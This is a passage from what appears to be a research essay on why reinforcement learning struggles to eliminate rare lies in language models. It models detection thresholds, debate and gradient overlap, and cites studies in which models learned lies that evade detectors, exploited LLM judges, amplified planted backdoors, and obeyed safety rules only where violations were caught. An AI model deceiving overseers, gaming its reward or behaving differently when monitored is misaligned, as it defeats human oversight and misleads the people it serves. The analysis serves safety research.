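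Dividing by the variance makes the push independent of p, as in replicator dynamics, but only when groups are very large. Davis and Recht derive a formula which shows that, with groups of fixed size, no method can do this if a rollout's weight depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the others in its group are. The difference in weight between a correct and an incorrect rollout then has only G possible values, where G is the group size, and the slope of the function is an average of them. As lies become rare, the other rollouts in a group are almost always correct, so the slope approaches a single finite value and the push becomes proportional to p. Changing the weights can change the constant of proportionality, but only larger groups can delay this until lies are rarer.

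Each of these functions is highest when every answer is correct, so Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to t itself. Their reasoning holds at that endpoint, but training meant to remove a one-in-a-million lie stops long before reaching it.

A method that works well for rare successes may do nothing for rare failures. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, whose objective approaches log t, where t is the success rate, as the number of rollouts grows. On mathematics problems it matched or beat GRPO, and it needed up to 20 times fewer attempts to solve a problem when a perfect checker picked out the correct answers. The slope of log t is 1/t, which is very large when successes are rare but close to 1 when failures are rare. GRPO's slope rises in both cases. The paper treats the rise near 100% success as a drawback because it gives extra weight to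 problems the model already solves, but that rise also strengthens GRPO's push against a rare lie.

A developer could minimise the logarithm of the lie rate, p, to keep the push against lies constant as they become rare. The theorem behind MaxRL, with success and failure swapped, shows that the gradient of log p is the average of ∇ log π(y) over lies alone. Estimating that average requires sampled lies, which ordinary sampling rarely produces.

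## What changes when a lie is penalised only if it is caught?

In the examples so far, every sampled lie earned less than the honest answer. Real scoring is less reliable because a person, a program or another model has to detect the lie. An undetected lie may earn more than the truth, as when a rater prefers a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know". How strongly training discourages lying then depends on how often the scorer catches lies, and below a certain detection rate, training encourages lying.

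### The detection threshold

Suppose a lie earns g more than the honest answer, and getting caught takes c off its reward. The detection rate q is the probability that the scorer catches a lie once the policy has told it. On average, a lie earns g − qc more than the honest answer, so the reward gap in favor of honesty is

Δ = qc − g.

In REINFORCE the update is proportional to the advantage, so the expected update depends only on this average, and the earlier equations still hold with the new Δ. The gap changes sign at q = g/c. Training rewards lying when q is below this threshold and only weakly discourages it when q is just above.

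The table uses g = 0.2 and c = 1, which puts the threshold at 0.2. The last two columns apply the elimination-time formula to a lie that starts at one in 1,000 replies and has to fall to one in 10,000.

| Detection rate, q | Reward gap, Δ | Rollouts needed | Lies sampled on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 56,000 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 150,000 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 900,000 | 230 |
| 0.21 | 0.01 | 4.5 million | 1,150 |
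| 0.2 | 0 | no expected change | – |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | lying becomes more common | – |

Halving q from 0.5 to 0.25 makes eliminating the lie six times slower. The expected penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the lie still gains 0.2, so its net disadvantage falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The smaller disadvantage also means that a policy can lie more often and still earn near-optimal reward. A policy within 0.001 of the maximum can lie in 0.33% of its replies at q = 0.5 and in 2% at q = 0.25.

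Chance affects the outcome more when q is near the threshold. At q = 0.25 and small p, each caught lie lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.16, and each uncaught lie raises them by 0.04. Three in four lies go uncaught, so the average fall is only 0.01 per lie. After a run has sampled 100 lies, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the scorer has caught fewer than 20, which leaves the policy lying more than it did at the start. At q = 0.5, this almost never happens.

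Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same kind of incentive analysis to AI agents that earn a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still earn more on average after penalties, Baum argues, training can lead the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted. The equations here cover only the first half of that argument, because they predict which outputs become more common but not how an agent interprets a rule.

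### False accusations

A scorer can also penalize honest answers by mistake. If it accuses a fraction f of them, at the same cost c, the gap becomes

Δ = (q − f)c − g.

With g = 0.2, c = 1 and q = 0.25, a false accusation rate of 5% reduces the gap to zero. At q = 0.5, the same rate reduces it only from 0.3 to 0.25.

False accusations do harm mainly by lowering the baseline, which here is the policy's average reward. If they reduce the reward of an almost entirely honest policy by an average of 0.05 per reply, the baseline drops by 0.05 and every sampled lie compares that much better with it. This slightly weakens the penalties for caught lies and strengthens the rewards for uncaught ones.

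A developer can prevent this by having a person check each accusation before it affects the reward. But when lies are rare, most accusations are false. Suppose q is 0.9, f is 0.01 and the policy lies once in 1,000 replies. A million replies then produce about 900 correct accusations and 10,000 false ones. If the policy lies only once in a million replies, they still produce about 10,000 false accusations but, on average, less than one correct one. As training makes lies rarer, the number of accusations to check therefore stays about the same, and the person has to check far more of them to find each lie.

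### When a larger penalty can replace better detection

Since Δ depends on the product qc, a developer who can't catch more lies could punish the caught ones more severely. Economists have studied this trade-off in criminal law. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. That expected utility depends on both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Raising the probability of conviction requires more police and courts, whereas a larger fine costs the state little extra, so large fines and infrequent detection look like a cheap combination.

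In the expected update, a larger penalty can make up for a lower catch rate. Catching half of all lies at c = 1 and catching one in 20 at c = 10 both give a gap of 0.3. The larger penalty also lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.02, so training can suppress lies that the scorer rarely catches.

Becker's offenders know the risk and can change their behavior without ever getting caught, but a policy-gradient algorithm responds only to penalties that it has actually applied. If a run samples ten lies and each has a 5% chance of being caught (q = 0.05), there is a 60% chance that the scorer catches none of them. The ten uncaught lies then make lying about 50% more common, however large the penalty would have been. At q = 0.5, the chance of catching none is about 0.1%. Becker notes a widespread belief among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction has more effect on crime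 than the severity of punishment, and could find no prominent theory that explained it. In policy-gradient training, at least in short runs, such a difference can arise because a larger penalty has no effect unless a lie is caught, while a higher q makes it more likely that one is.

Large penalties also magnify the effect of false accusations. Accusing 3% of honest answers wipes out the whole reward gap between honest answers and lies when q = 0.05 and c = 10, but only a tenth of it when q = 0.5 and c = 1. If lies are never caught (q = 0), no penalty is large enough to discourage them.

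If the lie is the only reason that rewards in a group differ, neither its gain g nor the penalty c affects the size of its advantage under GRPO. In a group of 16, the lie's advantage is −3.9 if it is caught and +3.9 if it isn't. GRPO therefore discourages a rare lie only if the scorer catches it more than half the time. With g = 0.2, c = 1 and a detection rate between 0.2 and 0.5, ordinary policy gradient makes the lie rarer, while GRPO makes it more common.

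This depends on the honest answers having equal rewards. If their rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold for a group of 16 would be about 0.21, close to the ordinary value.

### Debate

In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. A false claim costs its author only if the opponent exposes it and the judge agrees. If the opponent exposes a fraction e of false claims and the judge upholds a fraction j of those challenges, then

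q = e × j.

Suppose the winner earns 1 and the loser 0, and an honest debater wins half the time. A debater who makes a false claim wins 70% of the time if the claim survives, and loses if the judge upholds a challenge to it. Then g = 0.2 and c = 0.7, so the threshold is about 0.29. If the opponent challenges 40% of false claims and the judge upholds 70% of those challenges, the detection rate is 0.28. Training would slightly reward false claims, even though the judge is usually right about the ones that are challenged. If the opponent challenged 60%, the detection rate would be 0.42 and training would discourage false claims.

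If the reward depends only on who wins, a debater caught lying can't be penalised more than for losing. To penalise it more, the developer would have to add a separate penalty for false claims that the judge catches.

When lies are rare, the opponent also gets less practice at exposing them. If only one debate in 1,000 contains a false claim, the expected update to the opponent's response in a tabular policy is 1,000 times smaller than if every debate contained one. As the author becomes more honest, the opponent therefore improves more slowly at catching the remaining lies.

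True claims, by contrast, are common, so the opponent gets plenty of practice challenging them. If it challenges every claim, the judge alone decides which claims survive. Suppose the judge upholds 60% of challenges to false claims and 50% of challenges to true ones, and a debater whose claim survives wins 70% of the time if it was false and 50% if it was true. A debater who makes a false claim then wins 0.4 × 70% = 28% of the time, while an honest one wins 0.5 × 50% = 25%. Training still rewards false claims more, even though the judge rejects them more often.

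### When some lies are easier to catch

A single detection rate can hide large differences between lies. Suppose the scorer catches 90% of lies on half of the prompts, perhaps because the answers are easy to look up, and 5% on the other half. The policy starts by lying in 1% of its replies on every prompt, with g = 0.2 and c = 1 as before. The average detection rate over all lies is then 47.5%, well above the 20% threshold, even though the rate on half of the prompts is well below it.

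But the gap is 0.7 on the easy-to-check prompts and −0.15 on the hard-to-check ones. A tabular policy learns separately on each set of prompts.

| | Start | After 1,670 rollouts per prompt | After 3,300 rollouts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie rate on easy-to-check prompts | 1% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| Lie rate on hard-to-check prompts | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| Overall lie rate | 1% | 1.15% | 7.4% |
| Replies with a caught lie | 0.475% | 0.185% | 0.45% |
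| Share of lies caught | 47.5% | 16% | 6% |

(The middle column uses the approximation for small p. The full equation, which the last column requires, puts the overall rate after 1,670 rollouts at 1.13%.)

After 1,670 rollouts per prompt, lying has become slightly more common, although caught lies have fallen by about 60%. A developer who tracked only caught lies would wrongly conclude that training was working. Caught lies reach their lowest point after about 2,000 rollouts and then rise, because the policy lies so often on the hard-to-check prompts that even a 5% detection rate catches many lies. By the time caught lies are almost back at their original level, the policy lies more than seven times as often as it did at the start.

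A random audit would reveal the problem earlier. If experts carefully checked 1,000 random replies after 1,670 rollouts, they would find about 12 lies on average, compared with about four if lying had really fallen by 60%.

A KL penalty limits how much lying can increase. With a weight of 0.1, the odds of lying on a hard-to-check prompt can grow by at most a factor of e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, which would limit the lie rate on those prompts to about 4.3%.

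The two sets of prompts could also represent different situations instead of different subjects. Baum suggests that agents able to distinguish alignment training from ordinary task training can learn to follow safety rules only in alignment training. That would happen here if the scorer caught most violations in alignment training and few elsewhere. Baum also argues that a better monitor helps without solving the underlying problem. In this example, raising the detection rate on easy-to-check prompts from 90% to 100% would not slow the growth of lies on the other prompts. The developer would have to raise the detection rate on those prompts above 20%.

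### Training against a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences the reward. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply that the background contradicts. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector that estimates from a language model's internal activations whether a reply is deceptive. They then used the detector to label most of the rest.

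An undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. Based on these scores, the simulated raters preferred the lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 5% if the detector caught it. Cundy and Gleave used these preferences to train one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward model trained on the preferences, and another with DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns directly from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies and doesn't sample from the policy.

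Under GRPO, how often the trained models deceived depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate, the share of the dataset's lies that it caught. When this rate was below about 70%, the models deceived in the great majority of their replies, often more than 85%. Above that, they were mostly honest. In a closer look at 100 prompts, a model trained with a 57% true positive rate lied in 93% of its replies, and one trained with a 95% rate lied in 8%.

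The simple threshold doesn't predict a change near 0.7. With these scores, g is 1 and c is 3, so honesty should have the higher expected score once the detector catches more than a third of lies. At 57%, honesty's expected score is 0.71 higher. Even GRPO's threshold for a single lie in a group would be only 0.5.

The prediction fails because the detection rate does not stay fixed. The true positive rate is an average over the lies in the dataset, and the deceptive models ended up telling lies that the training detector almost always missed. A lie that nearly always escapes detection scores close to 2 on average, compared with 1 for the truth. As in the example with two sets of prompts, a good average detection rate gave little protection once training had shifted the policy toward the lies that were detected least often.

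Cundy and Gleave point out that an undetected lie remains the highest-scoring reply at any imperfect detection rate, so a true positive rate above 70% didn't remove the incentive to lie. They suggest that with a 90% true positive rate, the labelled data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to recognize them reliably. When they used a reward model trained on the exact scores instead, the models became honest only above a true positive rate of about 75%. They also expect larger reward models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the detection rate developers need.

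The KL penalty mattered most near the change, at a true positive rate of around 70%. There, about 90% of replies were undetected lies when the KL weight was below 0.05, and the share of deceptive replies fell toward zero as the weight increased. At a true positive rate of around 90%, changing the weight had much less effect.

DPO produced far less deception than GRPO. At realistic true positive rates, fewer than 25% of replies were deceptive, and the share rose gradually as the detector got worse. At a true positive rate of 82%, 15% of one DPO model's replies were deceptive, compared with 22% for the original Llama model on the same kind of question. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between DPO and GRPO to exploration, since GRPO trains on the policy's own replies and DPO trains on one fixed pair per question. That explanation fits the growth equation, because policy-gradient training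 can reinforce an undetected lie only if the policy samples one. But the experiments used a single dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the 0.7 figure may not apply to other datasets or larger models.

In the main experiments, high-cost labellers reviewed flagged replies, so false positives didn't affect the scores. In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave penalized every flagged reply automatically. The models were mostly honest at true positive rates of 80% to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where the detector also flagged many honest replies. The difference in average reward can't explain this rise, because honesty would still earn about 1.8 more than lying even with 99% of lies caught and 10% of honest replies wrongly flagged. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false positives may have given the reward model extra information about the detector, although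 the rise depends partly on one unusually deceptive model.

A detector is also harder to train when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave used about 3,000 known lies. Finding that many would require expert labels on about 6,000 replies if half of all replies were lies, 30,000 if 10% were, and three million if one in 1,000 were.

A detector can still be worth using. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 replies, of which 10% are lies, and a cheaper detector trained on 300 examples that catches 80% of lies with a 5% false positive rate. Finding the training examples and checking the flagged replies takes 18,000 expert labels. If the experts checked 18,000 replies at random, they would catch 15% of the lies. That is below the threshold of one third for the scores in this experiment, so lying would remain profitable.

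### How a rare rewarded output grows

When Δ is negative, the two-output equation describes growth instead of decline:

rate of change of p = 2(g − qc)p²(1 − p)².

With g = 0.2, c = 1 and q = 0.05, going from one lie in 10,000 replies to one in 1,000 takes 300,000 rollouts on the prompt. Reaching one in 100 takes another 30,000, and reaching one in 10 takes another 3,000.

If the scorer catches a lie less often than the threshold rate, the lie still becomes more common, but more slowly. The reward hack in the earlier example, which was never penalized, took about 25,000 rollouts to go from one in 1,000 outputs to half of them. A lie with the same gain of 0.2 takes about 51,000 rollouts if the scorer catches it 10% of the time.

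This kind of growth has happened in language models. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of a planted behavior from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training.

The time such growth takes is inversely proportional to both the output's starting probability, as noted earlier, and its average reward advantage. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model's judgments as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept as correct.

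The original model gave these answers in only 19 of 174,760 sampled replies. In control runs that started from such low rates, none of them became much more frequent within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to produce each kind of answer at a controlled rate before reinforcement learning. They then multiplied how often the model gave each kind by how often the judge accepted it.

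At least one kind of lie took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take off had the highest product of starting frequency and acceptance rate. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which kind would be first in six of those runs, and the model's starting frequency alone did so in two. The number of steps before takeoff was nearly inversely proportional to the product, as the equation predicts if the reward advantage is roughly proportional to the acceptance rate.

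The starting frequency mattered less later in training. In three of the four runs where the early leader had a lower acceptance rate than its rival, the rival had replaced it by the end.

The worthless answers increased sharply only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and not on problems it solved 76% of the time. An honest attempt at a hard problem usually earns no reward, so an accepted worthless answer stands out more from the rest of its group. Thus g is larger when honest attempts rarely succeed, and discouraging cheating requires a higher detection rate.

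Overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether training would exploit a judge. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with one that was 93.3% accurate. Training on hard problems exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the other in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted some worthless answers much more often. Overall accuracy, like an average detection rate, gives little information about which outputs a judge fails to catch.

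Some rare outputs never become common in training, even when they would earn more reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which one action usually works but the agent occasionally has to switch to another. When switches were needed most often, the agent learned to switch in 21 of 30 runs. At a lower frequency it learned in 10 of 30, and below that it never did. When switches were rarely needed, training cut the alternative action's initially small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the usual action.

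## Does the result hold in a neural network whose outputs share parameters?

Most of the calculations so far describe a tabular policy. In a language model, whose outputs share parameters, penalizing one lie also changes the probability of others, including lies that training never samples. Training that penalizes many common lies might therefore remove similar rare ones, which is the main objection to applying the tabular results to language models. The objection is partly right, because penalties on similar lies can lower a rare lie's probability thousands of times more strongly than penalties on the rare lie itself. But training penalizes the similar lies only when it samples them, so the effect fades as they disappear.

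### How a penalty on one output moves another

A small parameter update changes the log-probability of an output y by the dot product of the update and the gradient of log π(y). Inserting the expected REINFORCE update gives, to first order,

change in log π(y) = η × Σ π(v) A(v) K(v, y),

where the sum runs over every output v and

K(v, y) = ∇ log π(v) · ∇ log π(y).

K(v, y) is the overlap between the gradients of outputs v and y. If it is positive, an update that makes v less probable also makes y less probable. In a network, the sum includes outputs for other training prompts, weighted by how often each prompt appears.

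The rare lie's own term in this sum is tiny because it is proportional to the lie's probability. The terms for other outputs aren't scaled by that probability, so a common lie with a large overlap can change the rare lie's probability much more than the rare lie's own penalties do.

In a tabular policy, outputs on different prompts have zero overlap. Two outputs on the same prompt still overlap because they share a softmax denominator, which is how updates on common outputs changed the probability of the rare lie in the earlier three-output example.

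In a network, the overlap depends partly on how the model represents the text. The final layer computes the logits from h, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. Suppose a reply is a single token, either "yes" or "no", and the lies on two prompts have probabilities a and b. For the parameters of the final layer, the overlap between the two lies is

±2(1 − a)(1 − b) × (h · h′),

where h and h′ are the summaries for the two prompts. The sign is plus if both lies use the same token and minus if they use opposite tokens. A penalty therefore carries over most strongly between prompts that the network represents in a similar way. Earlier layers add further terms that have no such simple form.

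### A rare lie and a similar common one

In this example with invented numbers, a policy lies once in 100 replies on one prompt and once in a million on another. Whenever training changes the log-odds of the common lie, the log-odds of the rare lie change by half as much. We call this ratio the relative overlap and assume that it stays at 0.5.

After about 500,000 rollouts on the common lie's prompt, about 35 of them lies, the common lie's rate has fallen from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and its log-odds have fallen by 6.9. The rare lie's log-odds have fallen by half as much, so its rate has fallen only by a factor of about 32, from one in a million to one in 32 million. Without any overlap, it would take about 150 million rollouts on the rare lie's own prompt to lower its rate that far.

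At the start, the borrowed push is about 5,000 times as strong as the push from the rare lie's own penalties. By the end, the common lie has become a thousand times rarer, and the borrowed push has weakened by the same factor. To make the rare lie another 32 times rarer, training would have to make the common lie another thousand times rarer, which would take about 500 million rollouts.

The outcome depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows. It leaves out the rare lie's own penalties.

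| Relative overlap | Rare lie after a thousandfold cut in the common lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| −0.1 | 1 in 500,000 |

Training changes how a network represents its prompts, so the assumption of a constant overlap may not hold. The network may learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart and then suppress the common lie with little effect on the rare one.

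In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show a network learning this sort of distinction. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, which suits forward reasoning. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits backward reasoning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on solutions that used either method at random, so it often used the wrong one. Reinforcement learning on 1,024 harder puzzles then raised accuracy on held-out puzzles to at least 95%, mostly because the model learned which method to use on each kind of puzzle.

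The model improved on held-out puzzles, which a tabular policy could never do. But when 90% of the training puzzles favored forward reasoning, it still used backward reasoning on the others. Heavy training on one kind of question therefore need not change behavior on another kind that the network can recognize.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also fine-tuned some models on only one of the methods. Reinforcement learning did not teach these models the other method, and they plateaued at about 50% to 60% accuracy on the harder puzzles. Sharing parameters didn't help them find a method they practically never sampled.

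### When every related lie is rare

Now suppose that no similar lie is common. The policy lies once in a million replies on each of 100,000 prompts, and each prompt gets 1,000 rollouts. In a tabular policy, a run of this size barely changes the lie rate. If every pair of prompts has a relative overlap of 0.1, each sampled lie lowers the log-odds of lying by 0.2 on its own prompt and by 0.02 on every other prompt. The run then samples about 55 lies, and the lie rate falls to about one in 3 million on every prompt, including the many prompts where training never sampled a lie.

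With a relative overlap of 1, the policy learns as if all 100 million rollouts came from a single prompt, and the rate falls to about one in 21 million.

Sharing parameters greatly changes how fast a behavior's probability falls, but each tenfold cut still takes ten times as many rollouts as the one before. For a family of similar lies, the training pressure against them depends on how often the policy tells any of them, so it stays strong until they are all rare.

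### How sharing can spread a lie

Overlap can also be negative. Suppose the network represents two yes-or-no questions similarly, but the lie is "yes" on one and "no" on the other. Penalizing "yes" on the first question makes "no" more likely on both. If the relative overlap is −0.1, cutting the rate of the common lie a thousandfold doubles the rate of the rare one.

A positive overlap does harm when training rewards some lies. In the earlier example with easy-to-check and hard-to-check prompts, lying lowered the reward by 0.7 on average when it was easy to check and raised it by 0.15 when it was hard. The policy started by lying in 1% of its replies on both sets. If we treat each set as one prompt and give the two a relative overlap of 0.5, the penalties on easy-to-check lies at first outweigh the rewards for hard-to-check ones, and lying falls on both. On the hard-to-check prompts, the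 rate falls to about 0.8% after roughly 1,600 rollouts per prompt, whereas a tabular policy's rate would have doubled by then.

After that, easy-to-check lies are too rare to suppress the others, and the lie rate on the hard-to-check prompts starts to rise. Once it reaches about 1.6%, the rewards for those lies also begin to raise the lie rate on the easy-to-check prompts. So in this example, shared parameters delay the growth of undetected lies but eventually increase lying even on prompts where the scorer catches nearly every lie.

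This kind of unwanted spread also happens in practice. Reflection AI trained a version of its Beam model on tasks that sometimes required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations, which the developers reduced by adding penalties.

### The push from the lie's own prompt

Shared parameters give a rare lie extra help from other prompts. They do not rescue the push from its own prompt. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that when rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected gradient from a single prompt has a length of at most

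6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3).

Here L is the number of tokens in the reply, γ measures how strongly the logits respond to changes in the parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on the prompt. If almost all replies get the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

If a lie earns 0 and honest answers earn 1, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so for small p the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of p. Reducing p from 0.2 to one in a million lowers the bound by a factor of only about 54, while the tabular push falls by a factor of 160,000.

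The bound is this loose because it has to cover any pattern of rewards. With only two reward levels, a direct calculation does better. The average reward is 1 − p, so its gradient is −p × ∇ log p. As noted earlier, ∇ log p is an average of ∇ log π(y) over the lies alone, and for replies of L tokens none of those gradients is longer than √2 × L × γ. The gradient of the average reward is therefore at most

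√2 × L × γ × p.

In any network, the push from the lie's own prompt shrinks at least in proportion to p, unless the logits become much more sensitive to the parameters as lies become rarer.

Razin and colleagues were mainly interested in the opposite case, where almost all of a model's replies are bad. They tested two older language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied between replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rewards on those prompts only slightly.

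Razin and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the gradient of each batch. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because it enlarges all the prompts' contributions together, so prompts with little reward variation still contribute almost nothing by comparison. The same applies to a prompt that the model rarely answers with a lie, if the batch is full of prompts whose rewards vary widely. The researchers also found that raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus didn't adequately fix the problem.

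Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after fine-tuning on all of them. Supervised fine-tuning helps a model that rarely produces good replies, but it would do less for a model that rarely lies. If the honest answer has only one wording, the supervised loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of lying, and its gradient is also roughly proportional to p.

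Training can also put little pressure on the lie when rewards vary widely. If honest replies vary in quality, a large gradient may mainly train the model to favor the best honest replies.

### The Price equation for a rare trait

The Price equation tracks how common lying becomes without calculating every overlap. Let s(y) be 1 if an output is a lie and 0 if it isn't, and let w(y) be the factor by which an update multiplies the output's probability. The lie rate after the update is Σ π(y)w(y)s(y), so it changes by

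Σ π(y)w(y)s(y) − Σ π(y)s(y).

Since the new probabilities add up to one, the average of w over all outputs is 1. That makes the expression above the covariance of w and s. Now write w₁ for the average factor among lies and w₀ for the average among honest outputs, so that pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀ = 1. The change in the lie rate becomes

change in p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀).

When p is one in a million, the absolute change is small because of the factor p. The proportional change is (1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), which need not be small. If an update multiplies the probability of every lie by 0.9, the lie rate falls by a tenth however low it already is, and 22 such updates make lying about ten times rarer.

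In the two-output tabular case, w₁ − w₀ is about −2ηΔp(1 − p), which supplies the second factor of p in the earlier equation. The Price equation doesn't require that factor. In a network, penalties on common lies can make w₁ much smaller than w₀ even when the lie being measured is very rare. But the Price equation doesn't explain why w₁ and w₀ differ, so it can't be used to predict whether training will produce such a difference.

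### Traits that the reward doesn't mention

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where a trait becomes more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. This happens because the trait tends to occur in outputs that training reinforces or suppresses for other reasons.

In their tabular runs, described earlier, the average reward followed the same path over 2,000 updates in every setting but the trait didn't, so the reward curve alone didn't show what happened to the trait.

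Soubki and colleagues could calculate the covariance exactly for these small policies. A language model has too many possible outputs for that, so its covariance has to be estimated from samples. In the tabular runs, estimates based on at least 64 samples per update ended within about 0.005 of the true change, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.024. A trait with a probability of one in a million would usually not appear in samples of this size, and the estimated covariance would then be zero even if the trait's true rate were changing quickly in proportional terms.

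Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Except in a control group, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Every run had 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight replies per question.

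The researchers measured how far the model followed suggestions on 512 separate questions, giving two different wrong suggestions for each. The score was how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another wrong answer. A model that ignored suggestions would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1.

When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test after training. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or were absent, the final effect was close to zero. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. The Price estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

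These runs are good evidence that shared parameters matter. A tabular policy would have learned nothing about the test questions, since training used a separate set. In the runs where the suggestions were 50% accurate, copying them also earned no reward on half of the training questions. Copying still became more common, because a model that hasn't worked out the answer can't tell a right suggestion from a wrong one, so the rewards for copying right suggestions also reinforced copying wrong ones.

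In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside a model with 2 billion parameters while it learned to solve word problems. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to detect. Features that were initially more active in correct solutions generally became more active over 20 updates, and those linked to wrong solutions generally became less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. The Price equation needs an additional term for such internal traits, because the same output can produce different activity after an update. The researchers removed this term by freezing the layers up to the point of measurement.

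Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting. Calculating w requires both the old and new policies, so it can only be computed after the update. None of their experiments with language models tested traits as rare as one in a million.

### Forecasting how a trait will spread

Reflection AI did make forecasts, for Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters. If a fraction π of rollouts show some behavior, its log-odds change at the approximate rate

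2κηgπ(1 − π),

where g is the behavior's average reward advantage, in units of the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reflection AI estimated κη, a learning constant, from one completed run and used it for the others. The equation has the same form as the two-output result, with a single fitted constant in place of all the gradient overlaps.

A companion equation predicts how much the average reward will rise. Across 318 training runs, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best results the starting model could reach in several attempts. The behavior equation also predicted whether unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

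The success of these equations suggests that the factor π(1 − π) is useful well beyond tabular policies. But Reflection AI measured π and g from a few dozen scored groups, which would almost never include a one-in-a-million lie. The equation would also fail for a rare lie whose probability changes mostly because of updates to related behaviors that are common, since the lie's own π would no longer determine how fast it changes.

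Apollo Research and its co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. They report testing it across several kinds of reinforcement learning and a range of models. They hope such measurements will let researchers test the mostly qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread.

Honesty learned in one setting may also carry over to others. OpenAI reports evidence that training on beneficial behavior can generalize. Its researchers trained on a small amount of data from realistic conversations in areas such as health, education and law, which tested honesty, openness to correction and other traits under pressure.

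### Starting probability and variety of training

If learning carries over between prompts, a rare pattern can benefit from more varied training. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, explores this for reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward and then acts on that reasoning. The toy model divides rollouts into those with and without reward-seeking. Each group's success rate improves faster the more often the policy produces rollouts of that kind. Training on one environment, or type of task, also affects others, especially similar ones.

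In simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant from a lower starting probability if training included more environments. The boundary between the simulations where it became dominant and those where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

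The overlap formula makes this trade-off simple when every prompt gets the same number of rollouts and all pairs of prompts overlap equally. The borrowed push on any one prompt is then proportional to the number of other prompts times the rate at which they produce the pattern, so a pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts for the same push.

The trade-off in *Physics of RL* requires that reward-seeking be more successful on average than the alternatives and carry over between environments at least as well as they do. The post also assumes that getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't improve reward-seeking, an assumption its author considers unrealistic. The author suggests testing the model by giving language models known skills and starting probabilities, then training them on different numbers of environments.

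By the same arithmetic, varied training should help remove a rare lie if lying earns less than honesty in most environments and the network treats lies in different environments as similar. If scorers in most environments miss the lie and reward it, more variety would help it spread.

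## Can training sample the rare output on purpose?

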